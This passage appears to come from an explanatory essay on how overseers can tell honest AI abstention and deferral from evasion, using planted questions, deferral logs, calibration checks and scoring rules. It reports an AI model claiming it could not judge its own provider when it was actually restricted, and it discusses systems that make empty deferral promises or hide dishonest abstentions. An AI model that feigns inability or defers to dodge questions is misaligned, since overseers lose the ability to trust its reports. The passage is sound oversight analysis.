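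A system may also say it can't answer a question when it is actually restricted from answering. In the case study *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), a model maintained that it had no basis for judging its own provider, although it readily criticized other companies. A single case is weak evidence, but it shows why an overseer shouldn't rely on a system's own explanation.

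### Following up on a deferral

Deferral is easier to check than abstention because it includes a commitment. The harbour system's activity log will show whether it opened the investigators' report at nine, and the editor will know whether the system replied by ten. A log full of activity doesn't prove honest inquiry, since agents often keep searching a source they have already judged useless.

An overseer can ask the system in advance which findings would change its answer. If none would, it has no reason to wait. The overseer can also supply the missing evidence immediately and see whether the system then answers. If the system receives the inspection record it asked for and then asks for a maintenance log, the new request may be reasonable. If it keeps making new requests on one topic but not on others of equal difficulty, evasion becomes more likely.

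Some patterns appear only over many deferrals. Suppose a system has deferred on 100 questions, each time giving a claim an interim 60% chance of being true and naming a report that should settle it. If its estimates are calibrated and the reports are decisive, about 60 of the claims will turn out true and 40 false. If it has read the reports and still gives 90 of the claims about a 60% chance, it either asked for the wrong evidence or failed to use it.

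A daily penalty for delay also discourages empty promises. But the system might give vague answers instead, so the overseer should track deferrals, abstentions and deflections together.

### Abstaining to deter manipulation

A system can also have a legitimate reason to abstain more often than its uncertainty alone requires. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a classifier that people try to fool, as when job applicants embellish their résumés. The decision-maker announces a rule, and applicants then choose whether to change how they look to the classifier, though they can't change whether they are qualified.

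In the simplest case, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and everyone above 0 is qualified. Suppose faking is hard enough that nobody will raise their score by more than 1 point. If the classifier accepts everyone who appears to score at least 0, unqualified people between −1 and 0 will raise their scores to 0 and be accepted. They are a quarter of all applicants, so with a loss of 1 for each mistake, the average loss is 0.25.

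If the classifier instead abstains on every score between −1 and 1, at a loss of 0.3 each time, an unqualified applicant would have to reach 1 to get in. That isn't worth the effort, so none of them fakes. The quarter of applicants between −1 and 0 get no decision, and the average loss falls to 0.075. However, qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to get in.

The best abstention rule never leaves the decision-maker worse off, because never abstaining is one of the available rules. But it can increase faking when faking is easier. If applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 3 points, all the unqualified ones get in without abstention, after raising their scores by an average of 1 point. With the best abstention rule, only half of them get in, but those raise their scores by an average of 2.5 points, so total faking by unqualified applicants increases by a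 quarter.

A high rate of abstention on borderline applicants is weak evidence of evasion. But Rabanser and colleagues' dishonest lender could also excuse its abstentions by calling applicants borderline, so the overseer should check whether the lender or employer announced its abstention rule in advance and applies it to everyone.

### When penalties bring back guessing

If an overseer responds to evasion by penalizing every deferral, the penalty works against training that reduces wrong answers. On one logic puzzle in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained without a penalty for mistakes gave a wrong answer 62.5% of the time. A model trained with one could output "I don't know" instead, and it gave a wrong answer 4.7% of the time.

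If withholding an answer loses f points instead of scoring 0, and a wrong answer still loses L, the confidence threshold falls from L / (1 + L) to:

(L − f) / (1 + L)

If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3 (L = 3), the confidence threshold for answering is 75% when withholding has no penalty, 50% when it loses 1 point and 25% when it loses 2. If withholding loses 3 points, the system should always guess. A quota on withheld answers also encourages guessing. If 20 questions in 100 are unanswerable and the system may withhold only 5 answers, it has to guess on at least 15.

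The overseer can target evasion more precisely by penalizing only deferrals on planted questions that were answerable. If the system can't tell which questions were planted, its expected penalty for deferring depends on how likely it thinks the evidence is to settle the question. Suppose every question is subject to this check and a needless deferral loses 2 points. If the system estimates a 10% chance that a question is answerable, the expected penalty is 0.2 points and the threshold for answering is 70%, close to the original 75%. If it estimates a 90% chance, the expected penalty is 1.8 points and the threshold falls to 30%.

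The lower threshold discourages evasion, but it also pushes a system that can't answer to guess, as the bad experts do in Backus and Little's game. Until the overseer has ruled out inability, it is safer to diagnose the problem with planted questions and to keep any penalty for deferral small.
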